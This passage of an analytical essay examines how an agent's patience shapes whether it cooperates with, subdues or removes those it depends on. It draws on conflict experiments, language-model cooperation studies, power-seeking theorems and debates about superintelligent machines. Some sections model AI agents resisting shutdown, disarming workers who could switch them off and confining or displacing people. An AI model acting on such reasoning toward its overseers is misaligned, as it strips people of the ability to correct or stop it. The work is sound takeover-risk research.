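Duffy and colleagues removed this doubt by having people play a computer and telling them it would follow Grim trigger. The best plan was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and defect in every round if it was below. Among students in the laboratory, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent at a δ of 0.1 to 76 per cent at 0.7. People usually respond less strongly to δ when they play each other, judging by a 2018 survey of experiments by Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette.

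Yet only 1 to 3 per cent of participants, depending on the group, followed the best plan throughout. Between 40 and 54 per cent cooperated at least once after their own defection had made the computer defect permanently, which could only lose them points. Many others began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, although the chance of the game ending was the same in every round. They did this more often as they gained experience.

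The length of the future therefore affects people as expected, but it would still be dangerous to depend on a controller who behaved like these participants. He might keep his word for years and then break it because he felt his time was running out.

### When a victory lasts

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players start each round in the same position as the last. But a war can change who is able to fight the next one, since the winner may gain land and taxes that help it win again, or may leave the loser unable to resist.

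In the 1996 model by Skaperdas and Syropoulos, patience does harm when gains today make an agent stronger tomorrow. Agents who care more about the future then spend more on arms and have less left for production.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict Without Misperception or Incomplete Information*, extended the argument from arms spending to open war. In their model, the two sides know each other's strength and could avoid the damage of war by dividing what they are fighting over, but they can't make a binding agreement to stay disarmed. If they settle, both must keep paying for arms, whereas a victory may give one side a lasting advantage. They therefore fight when they care enough about the future.

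Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, applied similar reasoning to shifts in power. A side that is growing weaker may attack now, because its rival can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms after growing stronger. By this logic, a patient controller has a reason to strike at dependents who are gaining strength, even while they still obey.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, offer a simpler model. Two sides contest the same prize in every period, and each must pay to stay armed. They can share the prize each time. Or they can fight once, which destroys part of that period's prize but gives the winner all of it from then on, with no further need for arms. Let *D* be the damage from the fight and *F* the two sides' combined spending on arms per period. For the two sides taken together, a fight costs *D* today and saves *F*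 in every later period, so it pays when

*F* × δ/(1−δ) > *D*

The same multiplier, δ/(1−δ), made guards and informers worth more to a patient controller. The value of winning everything doesn't affect the comparison, because one side's gain is the other's loss. The odds of winning don't affect it either, as long as the sides can adjust their shares to reflect their strength. If staying armed cost nothing, the sides would never fight, however patient they were. In this model, a long future leads to war because it raises the total cost of an armed peace.

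Patience can also increase spending on arms. If each side chooses how much to spend and a fight destroys half of the prize, raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles each side's spending.

### Fighting in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students competed for a prize of 100 points per round. Each paid an arming fee of 30 points, and a fight destroyed another 30. The instructions used neutral words, with "split" for settling peacefully and "flip" for fighting. If either student chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random.

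When both split, each earned 20 points in that round and in every later round of the match. After a flip, the winner earned 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 and then got nothing. Flipping was therefore worth 5 points on average in the first round and 50 in each later round. Splitting was the better choice when

20/(1−δ) > 5 + 50δ/(1−δ), which means a δ below 1/3

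The students made 384 choices at each of three continuation probabilities.

| Continuation probability | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs in which both settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Settlements were rarer than individual choices to split, because one student could force a fight on the other. The rise from 63 to 66 per cent is too small to distinguish from chance, which is consistent with the theory, since fighting already paid more than splitting at 0.5. Students fought clearly more at 0.75 than at 0.5 (73 against 51 per cent) only in the first session, where the continuation probability increased from match to match. Across all three sessions, 40 of the 72 students never chose to fight less often when the continuation probability was higher.

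The experiment is good evidence that people choose conflict more often when a victory will benefit them for longer, but it doesn't show that real conflicts have these payoffs. The students earned only about $30 each on average, and they knew that a single flip would end the contest for good. McBride and Skaperdas cite civil wars since 1945, which have lasted more than seven years on average, as gambles on a long-term advantage. Wars that long also suggest that a decisive victory is hard to get. In the formula, a longer and more destructive fight means a larger *D*, which makes settlement more attractive.

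### When the rival is also a dependent

In this game, the loser contributes nothing to the prize, but a controller relies on its dependents, so getting rid of them would reduce what it wins. If the prize fell from 100 to 60 once the loser was gone, fighting would be worthwhile only at a continuation probability above 0.6. If it fell to 40 or less, fighting would never be worthwhile, however long the future.

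But if a controller can disarm the people it defeats and keep them working instead of driving them out, the prize may stay close to 100, and the controller no longer has to bargain with them. So when dependents do valuable work, a long future gives a controller more reason to subdue them than to destroy them.

The two kinds of game differ in whether an attack today takes away the other side's power to respond tomorrow. In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a betrayal can punish it in the next round, whereas the loser in the conflict game can never retaliate.

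A controller may be able to turn one game into the other. Suppose the employer who earns 75 points a round by keeping his promise could take 120 in every later round by breaking his workers' union. The change would be worth 45 × δ/(1−δ) points to him, which is 45 at a δ of 0.5, 405 at 0.9 and 4,455 at 0.99. Patience makes him keep his word while the workers can strike, but it also makes him willing to give up more points to end their ability to strike.

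McBride and Skaperdas suggest that their model could also apply to disputes between unions and firms. A union's strike fund and a firm's preparations for a lockout correspond to arms. A new contract is a settlement that lasts a few years, after which both sides must prepare again.

A controller may also fight one dependent to discourage the others. McBride and Skaperdas model a long-lived party that faces a new legal claim in every period, each from a different person. It can settle each claim, or go to court and hope that a victory deters later ones. Suppose that settling costs 10 coins a period. Going to court costs 30 coins once, with a 60 per cent chance of ending all later claims and a 40 per cent chance of raising the cost of each to 15. Going to court is then cheaper on average if the party's discount factor is above about 0.83. A less patient party would settle each claim as it arrives.

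The dependents' own horizons also matter. Each claimant in the model appears only once and gains nothing from a victory that would help later claimants. A controller that outlasts its dependents can therefore gain by fighting for a precedent that no single dependent has enough at stake to resist. A union or a village assembly may outlive its members, which gives dependents a longer horizon as a group.

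### Learning agents

Researchers have also varied the horizon of artificial agents. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) describes an early experiment in which Joel Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of simple agents by trial and error to collect apples in a simulated world. An agent could also fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while. Firing itself earned no reward, but it let the shooter collect apples without competition.

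Agents with a higher discount factor learned to fire at rivals more readily, because they gave more weight to the apples they would collect later. When apples were plentiful, even patient agents had little reason to fire. The result fits the conflict models, although firing removed a rival only temporarily. The agents competed for food and didn't need each other's work, so the experiment can't show how a patient agent would treat one it relied on.

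In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, algorithms can respond to the prospect of future rounds more like people do. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier research that varied the reward for cooperating and the probability that the game would continue. The same economic factors governed whether people and algorithms cooperated, though the algorithms cooperated less when cooperation was risky.

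### Language models

Only a few experiments with language models vary the horizon, and their results conflict. They usually state the horizon as a number in the prompt, so they test how a model uses that information rather than what it would do if training had made it patient.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas between language models and simple fixed strategies such as Grim trigger. After each phase, the strategies that had scored best became more common. With the payoffs they used, Grim trigger can sustain cooperation as long as the chance of the match ending after each round is at most 50 per cent.

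| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini changed its behaviour roughly as the theory predicts, and in the shortest games its written reasons almost always mentioned how soon the match might end. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when cooperation was no longer advantageous, and it died out before the tournament ended. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The mix of opponents also changed during the tournaments, so the horizon may not explain all of the difference.

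Zheng and colleagues tested six language models with Dal Bó's design. On average, the models cooperated 33 per cent of the time at a continuation probability of 0, 38 per cent at 0.5 and 38 per cent at 0.75, a much smaller rise than people showed. Individual models differed widely, with Claude 3.5 cooperating almost every time and DeepSeek-R1 almost never. Neither responded much to the continuation probability.

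The wording of the prompt also affected how often the models cooperated. They cooperated 33 per cent of the time when the prompt gave a continuation probability of 0, and 16 per cent when it gave the number of rounds as one, though both describe a one-round game. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 account for most of this gap. They may have been reacting to the mention of a possible future instead of working out how likely it was.

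*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In its prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection pays 1 point a round and mutual cooperation pays 2. The models averaged 1.10 points in a single game and 1.77 in repeated games at 0.8, so repetition helped. Changing the continuation probability made almost no difference, with averages of 1.86 at 0.7 and 1.84 at 0.9.

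This doesn't rule out an effect of future rounds on the models' choices, because all three continuation probabilities lie on the same side of 0.5, the threshold above which cooperation can be worthwhile in this game. A test at 0.3 and 0.7 would have been more informative. But *Playing Against the Machine* mentions earlier work in which GPT-4's behavior didn't change with the continuation probability, which the paper describes as the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games.

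When Tewolde and colleagues gave the models a new partner in every round and told them how that partner had recently behaved, the models cooperated less when the future was longer. In one version, the average fell from 1.54 points at 0.7 to 1.32 at 0.9. The theory gives no reason to expect this, and nobody has a clear explanation for it.

### Patience without punishment

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether patience produces cooperation without punishment. In its game, one agent could give up 1 point so that another received 5. No pair met twice, so the recipient couldn't directly repay a favour or punish a refusal. In some runs, however, recipients could tell the whole group how the donor had behaved, so later partners could refuse to help a selfish agent.

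With public messages, selfish agents can gain by cooperating once the discount factor reaches 1/5, which is what the helper gives up divided by what the recipient gains. Without public messages, they should never help, however patient they are. The table shows how often five of the eight models helped.

| Model | No messages, δ = 0.99 | Messages, δ = 0.1 | Messages, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 100% |
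| o4-mini | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 4% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 52% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 100% | 99% |

The first three models cooperated only when the discount factor was high and they had a reputation to lose. DeepSeek's written reasoning compared the point it would save by refusing with the help it would later lose. GPT-4o mini helped almost every time once there were messages, even when the discount factor was very low.

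Zhu and colleagues told the models to pursue their own interests and, in the main runs, also gave them some game theory. Some weaker models did worse without the theory, but it wasn't the main reason the models cooperated. Each condition had only five runs.

Communication among dependents may matter as much to their treatment as the controller's patience. People who deal with a controller only once can still protect each other if they are able to warn whoever comes next. A patient controller then has a reason to treat each of them well, but also a reason to stop them from communicating. Slaveholders' legislatures had a similar motive when they banned teaching slaves to write.

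All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. More importantly, the players in these comparisons had equal power. None of the experiments let a patient model choose between keeping a bargain with a weaker model and permanently removing the weaker model's ability to refuse.

Simulations of shared resources are more relevant, because agents that take too much early on have less to take later. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that, in theory, users deplete a shared resource if they are impatient enough. But these simulations often keep the horizon fixed. For example, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) has five agents fish a shared lake for at most 12 rounds and varies how many fish the lake can support.

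*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) varies how equally power is divided among four agents, who draw on a common pool of money that doubles after each round, up to a maximum. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full, while greater inequality made it collapse earlier and more often. Every game had the same limit of 12 rounds, so the results don't show whether a longer future would have made the powerful agents take less or increase their control over the others.

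## Discounting and power-seeking in models of artificial agents

It is hard to make a language model more patient without changing anything else about it. In a mathematical model of an agent, patience is a single number, the discount factor γ, so we can raise it and work out which choices become better.

The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. At every step, the world is in one of several *states*, each of which has a *reward*, and the agent chooses an *action*. The next state, or the probability of each possible next state, depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward after later rewards are discounted by γ.

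Some AI researchers expect artificial agents to seek power for the reason Hobbes gave, as a means to whatever they want later. This follows from a more general idea called *instrumental convergence*, which is that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or gathering resources, help with almost any final goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of this idea as theorems and proved them.

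### Power as an average over many goals

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let *R*(*s*) be the reward in state *s*, and let *V*(*s*, γ) be the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting there. Then

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)] over many reward functions

Each reward function stands for a different goal. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in state *s* and can't affect that reward. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

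Suppose every state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, it is 3/4, and with *n* it is *n*/(*n*+1).

This isn't the same as power over other people. A hermit with good tools and many skills could have a lot of it.

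### A dead end and a hub

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a dead end, where it stays forever. The other leads to a hub. At the next step, the agent moves from the hub into any one of three rooms and stays there. The rewards in all five places are drawn independently from the same distribution.

If γ is 0, the agent compares only the dead end with the hub itself, and the hub is better for half of all reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the single step in the hub stops mattering. Each of the four lasting outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them can be reached through the hub, so the hub is better for three-quarters of reward functions.

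With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that favours the hub is 1/2 + γ/4. If the agent must pass through ten places before it can choose a room, the share is 1/2 + γ¹⁰/4.

| Discount factor γ | Three rooms, after one place | Three rooms, after ten places | 99 rooms, after one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.0% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% | 94.1% |
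| 0.99 | 74.8% | 72.6% | 98.5% |

Patience makes the most difference when the options are far away. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 hardly affects the choice when the rooms are close, but it raises the share by 14 percentage points when they are ten places away. But if the hub led to only one room, the share would stay at 50 per cent however patient the agent was.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states, so they don't have to assume that rewards are independent. Suppose the four lasting outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Of the 24 ways to assign these values, six put the 4 in the dead end and 18 put it in one of the rooms behind the hub. Any assignment that favours the dead end can be turned into one that favours the hub by swapping the dead end's reward with a room's. Turner and colleagues call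 an action best for "most" reward functions if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

One of their results holds at every discount factor. If an action offers copies of all the paths that another action offers, and the two lead to separate parts of the world, the action with more options is better under most reward functions. An agent therefore doesn't need a long horizon to keep its options open. But the paths have to match step by step, so the result doesn't apply to the hub, whose rooms start giving reward one step later than the dead end does.

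Other results don't need this exact match, but they apply only to an agent that maximises its average reward per step, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. That average depends only on where the agent ends up. Models often represent shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave, so if the agent could end up in several other places, avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual score. Moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while the other moves leave thousands of outcomes possible.

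Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains more power than another at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left to future work whether their results about which actions are optimal also hold for γ close to 1. The theorems also assume a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and an agent that always finds the best policy. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the work to many decision-making procedures that aren't optimal.

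### Longer horizons change which positions are powerful

Suppose an agent can start at a market or on a road. From the market it can go to any of three places, but all of them lead to the same final state. From the road it can go to only one place, where it then chooses among three lasting outcomes. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 3/4 − γ/4 at the market and 1/2 + γ/4 on the road, where γ is the discount factor. The agent has more power at the market when γ = 0.1 (0.725 to 0.525), equal power at both when γ = 0.5, and more power on the road when γ = 0.9 (0.725 to 0.525).

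In a similar reversal in Turner's thesis, going down gains more power than going up when γ is near 0 and less when it is near 1. More patience can therefore change which positions give an agent power. A short-sighted agent gains power by having many choices at the next step, and a far-sighted one by keeping many lasting outcomes within reach. Turner also argues that the ranking of states by power stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, so making an already very patient agent more patient would not change which positions give it the most power.

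Patience also makes reversible moves less important. If an agent can step back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. When γ is 1, an agent that can stay where it is never expects to gain power by moving, because its current power already includes anything it could build or reach later, with no discount for delay. It can still lose power by doing something it can't undo.

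For a very patient agent, seeking power in this sense mostly means avoiding irreversible losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. For most goals, it is better for the robot not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it removes options. An agent would have the same kind of reason not to kill a worker whose skills it might need, but it would also have a reason to stop that worker from switching it off.

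An optimal agent sometimes chooses the state with less power. Turner describes a small environment in which, at a discount factor of γ = 0.12, about 91 per cent of reward functions drawn from one distribution favour a path through the less powerful state. Power measures how well an agent can do on average across goals, so a few goals with very large gains can raise a state's power even if most goals favour the other path.

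### From keeping options to taking resources

Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power would take power away from others. In the thesis, Turner also predicts, without proving it, that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world.

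The conjecture doesn't account for whether the agent needs the others. We can use the definition of power to see how much this matters.

Suppose an agent's workers can produce any one of three lasting outcomes for it. In each year after the first, there is a 5 per cent chance that they switch it off for good. The agent could remove this risk by disarming them, but they would resent it and could then produce only two of the three outcomes. Rewards, including the reward for being switched off, are again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

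| Discount factor γ | Power if workers can switch it off | Power if it disarms them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The agent has more power with free workers as long as the discount factor γ is below about 0.91. Above that, the yearly risk from free workers adds up to a greater loss than the outcome the agent gives up by disarming them. A more patient agent therefore gains power by disarming the people it relies on, even if it has no wish to harm them.

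If disarmed workers could produce only one outcome, the agent's power after disarming them would be 0.5. For any γ below 1, it would then do better to leave them free. As with the employer and the union, patience leads to more control only if the workers remain useful enough after they are disarmed.

### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured how one agent's power varies with another's. They placed two simulated agents, a "human" and an "AI", in a maze with 31 cells. Each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, and the two agents' rewards were unrelated. The human first learned the best policies for its goals while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then fixed the human's policies and let the AI learn the best response to each of them. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems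 fixed.

They then calculated both agents' power for every pair of positions, and the correlation between the two agents' power. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more power one agent had, the less the other had. They did this with short-sighted and far-sighted agents, and with a version of the maze in which the agents couldn't occupy the same cell and so could block each other.

| Discount factor of both agents | Agents can pass through each other | Agents block each other |
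|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The agents' interests in positions conflicted in all four cases, even though their goals were unrelated. The conflict was milder for far-sighted agents than for short-sighted ones when the agents could pass through each other, and equally strong when they couldn't.

Blocking had opposite effects at the two horizons. Short-sighted agents both lost power when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI, however, had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had little power there. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they didn't publish the data for the values in between.

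The correlation was the same at both horizons, but only the far-sighted AI gained from confining the human, and only in a few positions. An average over hundreds of positions can hide this danger. If the AI could steer towards those few positions, they would matter much more than the average.

Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. The human also never learned to respond to the trained AI, so it couldn't punish bad treatment as players in a repeated game can. And the AI didn't rely on anything the human produced. A better test of how controllers treat dependents would give the AI a reward it could earn only with the human's help. *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, the series that includes the maze study, also presents POWERplay, an open-source toolchain that might make such a test easier to run.

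### When the chance of near-absolute power matters

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the claim that agents seek power is partly true but often doesn't help predict what they will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) considers an agent that cares about final outcomes, rather than rewards at every step, and knows the odds of each outcome. The agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of odds from there. If a position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer it. Surviving usually offers everything that not surviving does and more, since an agent that survives could still choose to do nothing.

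Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which positions agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each.

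An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the position in which it can rule the disaster out, because the other position leaves it with a 1 in 12 chance of disaster. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the other position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 3 in 12 instead of 1 in 9. We can't tell which power an agent will seek without knowing which kind of agent it is. An AI that would accept almost anything except being switched off might care mainly about security, while one with a rare and demanding goal might try to get more out of the people who work for it.

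Tarsney thinks the argument is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power makes almost every goal easier to achieve. The exceptions are agents that already expect to do very well without it, or that would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world where many parties hold power and nobody can hope to dominate, he expects the argument to be little help in predicting what agents will do.

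His model has no discount factor, but patience would affect whether an agent gains by seeking control. Suppose an agent achieves 60 per cent of what it wants each year by working with people. It could instead spend ten years struggling for control, achieving 30 per cent a year. After that, it has an 80 per cent chance of achieving 90 per cent a year for ever and a 20 per cent chance of achieving nothing. The struggle is worthwhile only if the annual discount factor, γ, is above about 0.967. As in the contests over a lasting prize, patience makes fighting more attractive. But if working with people already gave the agent 75 per cent a year, no amount of patience would make the struggle worthwhile, because the agent could expect an average of only 72 per cent a year afterwards.

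An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. He thinks that once people want different things and won't give way, one person's power must at least partly reduce another's. He leaves to later work the question of when a power-seeking agent would also try to disempower others.

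### Would agents seek power to a catastrophic degree?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems don't support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to show AI is an existential danger, the theorems would have to show that agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would be catastrophic if they succeeded.

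One of his objections is that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, and that the step from that to disempowering humanity is only a conjecture. He is right, and they call it a conjecture themselves. But even if an AI never disempowered humanity, workers would lose an important freedom if it stopped them from switching it off.

Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off some of an agent's options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Like the old claim about dependents, this argument gives an agent a reason to keep people capable of useful work. But capable people who can refuse or resist may also close off some of the agent's options, so the argument doesn't clearly give the agent a reason to leave people free.

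Another objection is that designers could easily remove the danger by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the dead end in the earlier example became a Dreamland with nine places where the agent could stay, nine of the twelve lasting outcomes would be in Dreamland. As γ approached 1, Dreamland would be better than the hub under three-quarters of reward functions.

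Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them equally, counting states is a poor guide to what agents want. The second possibility seems more likely, and it weakens the case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown just because many other states exist. Agents might still resist shutdown, since an agent with a particular goal may need to keep running to achieve it.

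His last objection is that reassigning an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent itself. He values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Someone could swap those two values on paper, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a person who prefers robbing her. An AI trained to learn human values might likewise be very unlikely to end up with most of the goals counted in the theorems.

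Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, so some reward functions are more likely than others, but they think it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney, answering an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but he points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

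Thorstad's evidence that training can instil better goals is fairly weak. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused for sensible moral reasons. Its refusal shows that it could recognise the right answer, but Turner argues in his thesis that an AI may know what people want and still not act on it. The model also had nothing to gain in that conversation by acting differently.

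An agent with good goals might look after people very well and still refuse to let them turn it off. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek power, in Turner's sense, to benefit humanity. If it cared about people many years from now, it would count being switched off today as losing everything it could have done for them, and the more patient it was, the greater that loss would seem.

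## Should an AI that depends on people be patient or short-sighted?

A patient AI might look after people because it will need their work for years, but it might also fight them because it would lose years of activity if they switched it off. Thompson, who applies Olson's account of bandits and kings to machines, expects a patient superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to leave people enough to keep producing. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues want governments to stop companies from building highly capable AI that plans far ahead.

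### Four cases of a machine that wants zinc

Thompson's machine gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips. To make them, it needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal.

In the mildest case, people can still punish theft, for example by capping the machine's electricity or cutting off its internet access. If punishing the machine would hurt them less than putting up with the theft, they will do it, so the machine buys the zinc instead of stealing it. Its patience makes no difference, because the punishment is immediate.

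Thompson then supposes that the machine is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and that people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. A patient machine takes only part of the zinc so that people stay, while an impatient one takes everything. People leave afterwards, which limits later thefts but doesn't prevent the first theft.

If people cannot leave, the machine faces the same choice as a ruler, to tax them or seize what they have, and it taxes if it is patient enough. Thompson thinks it might even commit to a fixed tax rate or a cap on its share, so that people would dare to produce more. But nobody could enforce the limit, which is the problem Olson saw with autocrats' promises.

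For the worst case, in which the machine gets only one chance to take from people, Thompson adapts a model of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People produce only what they need to survive, which leaves little to steal, and offer to produce more, such as zinc, if the machine pays in advance. Suppose the deal is worth 10 coins to the machine when the zinc arrives, and the best other use of its effort is worth 8 coins now. The machine accepts if its discount factor over the wait is at least 0.8.

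The machine in this last case can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but Thompson doesn't let it force them to work. Slaves also had reason to produce no more than they needed, and their owners whipped them to make them produce more.

In Thompson's model, the worst outcome is that people lose everything in every period. He concludes that this requires a short-sighted machine that people can neither punish nor leave. People could still suffer terribly if only two of these conditions held. For example, a short-sighted machine with rivals robs its people once, and if it takes their food, they might not survive to move to a rival.

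Thompson expects a patient enslaver to feed, heal and educate people, but even a patient enslaver would do so only when it benefited. It might not benefit from educating them, since American legislatures sought to control slaves by banning people from teaching them to read.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Backups could keep it running indefinitely, so most of its existence would lie in the future. But even a program that can last forever may give no weight to next year if its training rewarded only hour-long tasks. It may also act short-sightedly because it expects to lose its position. Suppose it is designed with an annual discount factor of 0.99, but a rival or newer version has a 40 per cent chance of displacing it each year. Its combined discount factor is then about 0.59, low enough for the ruler in the earlier tax example to seize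 everything.

### Would human work stay worth having?

A patient machine has a reason to preserve people's output only if that output is worth something to it. Thompson defends this assumption with *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The machine might make zinc more efficiently than people, but its computing power could be worth more in designing nanomachines. It would then do better to leave the zinc to people.

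Yudkowsky illustrates the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries. In Freedonia, 10 hotdogs take 6 hours to make and 15 buns take 4 hours. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes only hotdogs and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, each country still ends up with 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

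Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, objects that this arithmetic assumes both countries survive. After cars arrived, a horse's work was sometimes worth less than the hay it ate. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but the land could be worth more to the settlers than anything its inhabitants would sell.

Suppose a person's work is worth 10 coins a year to a machine, and the land and energy that person uses would earn the machine 6 coins in another use. The machine gains 4 coins a year by leaving the person alone. If it later learns to earn 12 coins from the same land and energy, leaving the person alone loses it 2 coins a year, even if the person still has a comparative advantage in making zinc. The present value of those losses, counting this year's, is 20 coins at a discount factor of 0.9 and 200 at 0.99. A patient machine would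 therefore pay more than a short-sighted one to clear people off the land.

People don't need much energy, at least in principle. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's output. He still expects a machine that is indifferent to people, and that can always use more energy, to take Earth's sunlight, because leaving it would mean giving up energy for no benefit. This argument depends on the machine's demand for energy being unlimited. A machine with modest aims might lose too little by sparing people to justify a fight.

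Replacement is the more immediate problem for Thompson's argument. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and computers can do every kind of work if they have enough of it. In this model, a person's wage can't stay above the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If that computing power is worth 5 coins a year, nobody will pay the person 6. This cap works like the replacement price in the slave owner's calculation.

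Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve essential jobs for people. Suppose only people produced energy, and computers did everything else. The supply of energy would stay roughly fixed while other output grew, until a shortage of energy held back the whole economy. It would then be profitable to use computers to produce energy too. In the long run, computers therefore do some of every kind of "bottleneck" work, Restrepo's term for work that growth requires, and people's share of total income falls towards zero.

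Fortune (2026) highlighted a more cheerful part of Restrepo's argument, that much of today's work may never be important enough to automate. His examples include live performance and hospitality. But this work has value in his economy because people want it. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no use for a concert, so the jobs safest from automation in his model would do the least to protect people under Thompson's machine.

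Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, because they could always set up a zone without the new technology and carry on as they had. He acknowledges that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land and energy, for which the zone would have to compete. The argument also requires somebody to protect the zone's property. People ruled by Thompson's machine couldn't withdraw to such a zone unless the machine let them.

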